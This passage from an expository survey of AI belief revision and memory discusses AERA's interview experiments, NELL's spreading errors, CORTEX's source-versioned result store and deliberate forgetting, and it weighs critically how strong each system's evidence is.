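*Cumulative Learning With Causal Relational Models* describes a later form of this process, in which the system tries out variants of a model in a sandbox before they can affect its actions. If the model was right, the system tries more general variants. If it was wrong, the system separates the cases the old model still handles from those that need a new one. The supplier example requires this split, with one model for orders before 1 March and another for orders after it.

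The system still has to find the dividing line. The bus procedure keeps the values that are the same in every case and lets the others vary, so given refusals on three different dates, it would treat the date as irrelevant. The later paper allows patterns with ranges of values, such as "after 1 March", but doesn't show how the system would find the right range among the many that fit three refusals.

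### The interview experiment

In AERA's main demonstration, an agent called S1 learned to take part in a mock television interview. Two people sat in front of screens that showed them as animated figures at a table with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and a speech recogniser turned their words into text. S1 watched, then took over as interviewer or interviewee.

S1's developers started it with commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what these commands do. They also gave it categories for what it saw and heard and a few goals, but no grammar. One goal was to please the interviewer, and S1 could recognise that it had done so when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

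| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking for blocks and spheres to be moved | Discussing how to recycle everyday objects |
| Language | A few fixed sentence fragments | 100 words in many sentence forms |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture and that "it" refers to the object under discussion. In the second, S1 asked and answered questions, such as which of two containers causes more greenhouse gases, in complete sentences. The people had also shown S1 that the interviewer interrupts when time is running out. A person then deliberately gave long answers to the first questions. S1 hadn't seen this situation before, but it predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted.

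These results are impressive for a system that began with so little, but the absence of errors is weaker evidence than it seems. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) reports that S1 kept observing until it could perform either role without mistakes. The recordings of the second experiment lasted about 15 minutes, or around 100 turns at the pace of the training sessions. A system with a 3% error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in that many turns. The interviews were between two of the system's developers, whose question-and-answer pairs were all correct and consistent, and S1 later talked to one of them.

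Nobody taught S1 a convention and then changed it, so the experiment shows that AERA can acquire knowledge but doesn't test whether it can replace an established belief. Nivel and colleagues say that the system learns only when something unexpected happens, can't plan its own experiments, and has difficulty with hidden causes. An unannounced change in a supplier's policy is one example of a hidden cause.

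Later evidence is sparse. OpenAERA's *Publications* lists the project's key papers up to 2023, but the only demonstrations under its evaluation heading are two 2014 papers on the interviews. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines the evidence behind claims that AI systems improve themselves. It grades the 2013 report E0 and some other systems E4. The grade applies to the claim of self-improvement, not to how well S1 learned to give interviews.

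### NELL and the spread of errors

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, shows what can happen when revision is weak. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 to read web pages day and night and collect facts on a wide range of subjects. The group gave it categories and relations, such as "city" and "plays for team", with a few examples of each. Several programs then proposed new facts, one from the wording of sentences, another from lists and tables. NELL promoted a proposal to a belief if one program gave it high confidence or several programs agreed on it. It also used rules, such as one that nothing could be both a city and a company.

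*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson et al., 2010) reports that after 67 days NELL had about 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct. Accuracy fell during the run, from 90% for beliefs added in the first third to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Some of the decline may have come from the easy facts running out, but mistakes could also lead to more mistakes, because NELL learned from its own beliefs and at that stage never demoted any.

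Mitchell described one chain of errors to the *New York Times* in 2010. NELL had filed "Internet cookies" under baked goods. From sentences about people deleting their cookies, it then learned that other things people delete, such as computer files, were baked goods too. Truth maintenance could undo these errors only if the system had recorded that the belief about files came from a sentence pattern and that the pattern came from the cookies entry. Correcting that entry alone would leave the pattern in place to cause more misclassifications.

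NELL ran for years, with occasional corrections from people. By 2018, according to Mitchell and colleagues in *Never-Ending Learning*, it had gathered about 120 million beliefs, held with varying confidence. It is the only system in this section that has collected knowledge on this scale outside a small world.

### Agents that store conditions and sources

Agents built on language models usually keep what they learn as text, and a note such as "returns within 14 days" has no links to its source or to the conclusions drawn from it. *CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) adds those links. For every completed task, it stores the answer, the facts that decided it, the reasoning steps, the program that checked it, and the exact versions of the sources and tools. It identifies each version by a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes whenever the file does.

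When a source changes, CORTEX marks every stored result that depends on it as challenged. The results stay in the store, but the agent can't use them as current until they are rechecked. This applies Doyle's idea to whole tasks. For a new task, the system can replay an old result if all the conditions match, adapt one and check each changed step, work out a new answer, or pass the case to a person when an important fact is missing.

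Keerthana and Gupta give the example of a service open to people aged 50 or over. A second version of the rule lowers the minimum age to 45, so a 47-year-old becomes eligible. The system stores this result with its conditions and can reuse it for a 48-year-old. A third version then raises the minimum age to 49. The digest no longer matches, so the system can't reuse the old result, and it works out that the 48-year-old has lost access. It can still reuse the general procedure of lining up the two versions and comparing them on the same facts.

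In a test of reusing stored results, CORTEX got all 1,000 invented cases right, half about medical recommendations and half about insurance coverage. A variant that ignored expiry dates got 409 of the 500 medical cases and 399 of the 500 coverage cases right, and one that mixed old and new versions of the sources got 279 and 259 right. So when rules change, it matters a great deal that the agent tracks versions.

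The perfect score is less informative because an ordinary program that applied the same rules afresh to every case also got everything right, and because the answer key used the same reading of the sources as the system. Reviewers who compared the cases with the sources found full support for 464 of the medical cases but only 334 of the coverage cases. Reuse cut the number of rule evaluations by more than 60%, but the time per case hardly changed because looking up and checking old results took about as long as the skipped evaluations would have.

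The 1,000 cases came from eight families of rules that people had selected and encoded. In a further test, CORTEX handled each family with no stored results from it, but the rules for that family were already written, and solving the cases from scratch gave the same answers with less effort. A trial with language models had only four test cases, and a single model call also solved all four. CORTEX is therefore a good design for invalidating old results, but there is little evidence so far that it helps an agent learn. It also can't react to a change it hasn't registered. If the supplier changes its terms and the agent doesn't download the new page, the old digest still matches.

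### Forgetting on purpose

Withdrawing a false belief is different from forgetting a useless one. If a notice changes a 30-day limit that an agent has stored, the agent should stop acting on the old limit at once but keep the entry. The old limit may still apply to earlier orders, and the agent will need it again if the notice turns out to be a forgery. The entry should go in an archive that the agent doesn't search in ordinary work, because a language model may retrieve it from the active notes and treat it as current.

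Forgetting removes knowledge that may be true but isn't useful enough to keep. AERA deletes the models it has gone longest without using. This rule takes little computation and is often sensible, but it can delete valuable knowledge that is rarely needed. Suppose one note saves the agent a dollar every day and another, about how to handle a product recall, saves $50,000 once every five years. The first is worth $365 a year and the second $10,000, but the rule would delete the recall note first. An agent that considered how much it would lose without each note would keep it.

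Merging also involves forgetting. When AERA replaces two conditions about particular buses with one about line 19, it saves space and gains a rule for buses it hasn't seen. But if it deletes the original cases and line 19 later splits into two routes, it has no cases left for working out how the routes differ. *Cumulative Learning With Causal Relational Models* allows the system to keep the detailed models and bring them back when it needs more precision, but keeping them uses the space that merging was meant to save.

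### Clean revision in narrow domains

Critics object that explicit systems have worked only in small, prepared worlds, and the record supports them. S1 talked about recycling with 100 words, and CORTEX had eight families of rules. Brady's examples for DriftNARS are small worked runs, such as an agent that learns from two demonstrations to grab food when it sees some, and Brady warns that plans with several steps aren't certain to succeed. NELL did cover a wide range of subjects, but its accuracy fell.

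An explicit system can change one belief without altering related ones, which methods for editing facts inside a network's weights still can't do reliably. This advantage doesn't depend on the subject, since the program that relabels the inspection schedule works the same way for a hospital's drug list. But it applies only after the knowledge has reached the store in the right form, and NARS's old conclusion about day 25 shows that keeping beliefs as separate entries doesn't ensure a clean revision unless the entries are linked.

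The narrowness comes mainly from the earlier step of turning messy experience into exact statements, which language models do much better than NELL's programs did. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) combines language models with formal reasoning by translating English reasoning problems into programs that a version of NARS can run. Its benchmark keeps only the examples whose programs give the right answer, so it doesn't show how often translations fail.

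An agent could divide the work in the same way. The language model would read the supplier's e-mail and propose the new limit and the entries that depend on it, and an ordinary program would store the links and follow them after each change. The links would be the least reliable part. Language models wrote unsupported details into about a fifth of the memories that Liu and Zhao examined, and they could presumably also invent a dependency or miss one. An invented link would make the agent recheck an entry that was fine, but a missing one would be harder to notice, because the inspection would stay on day 25 until a return was refused.
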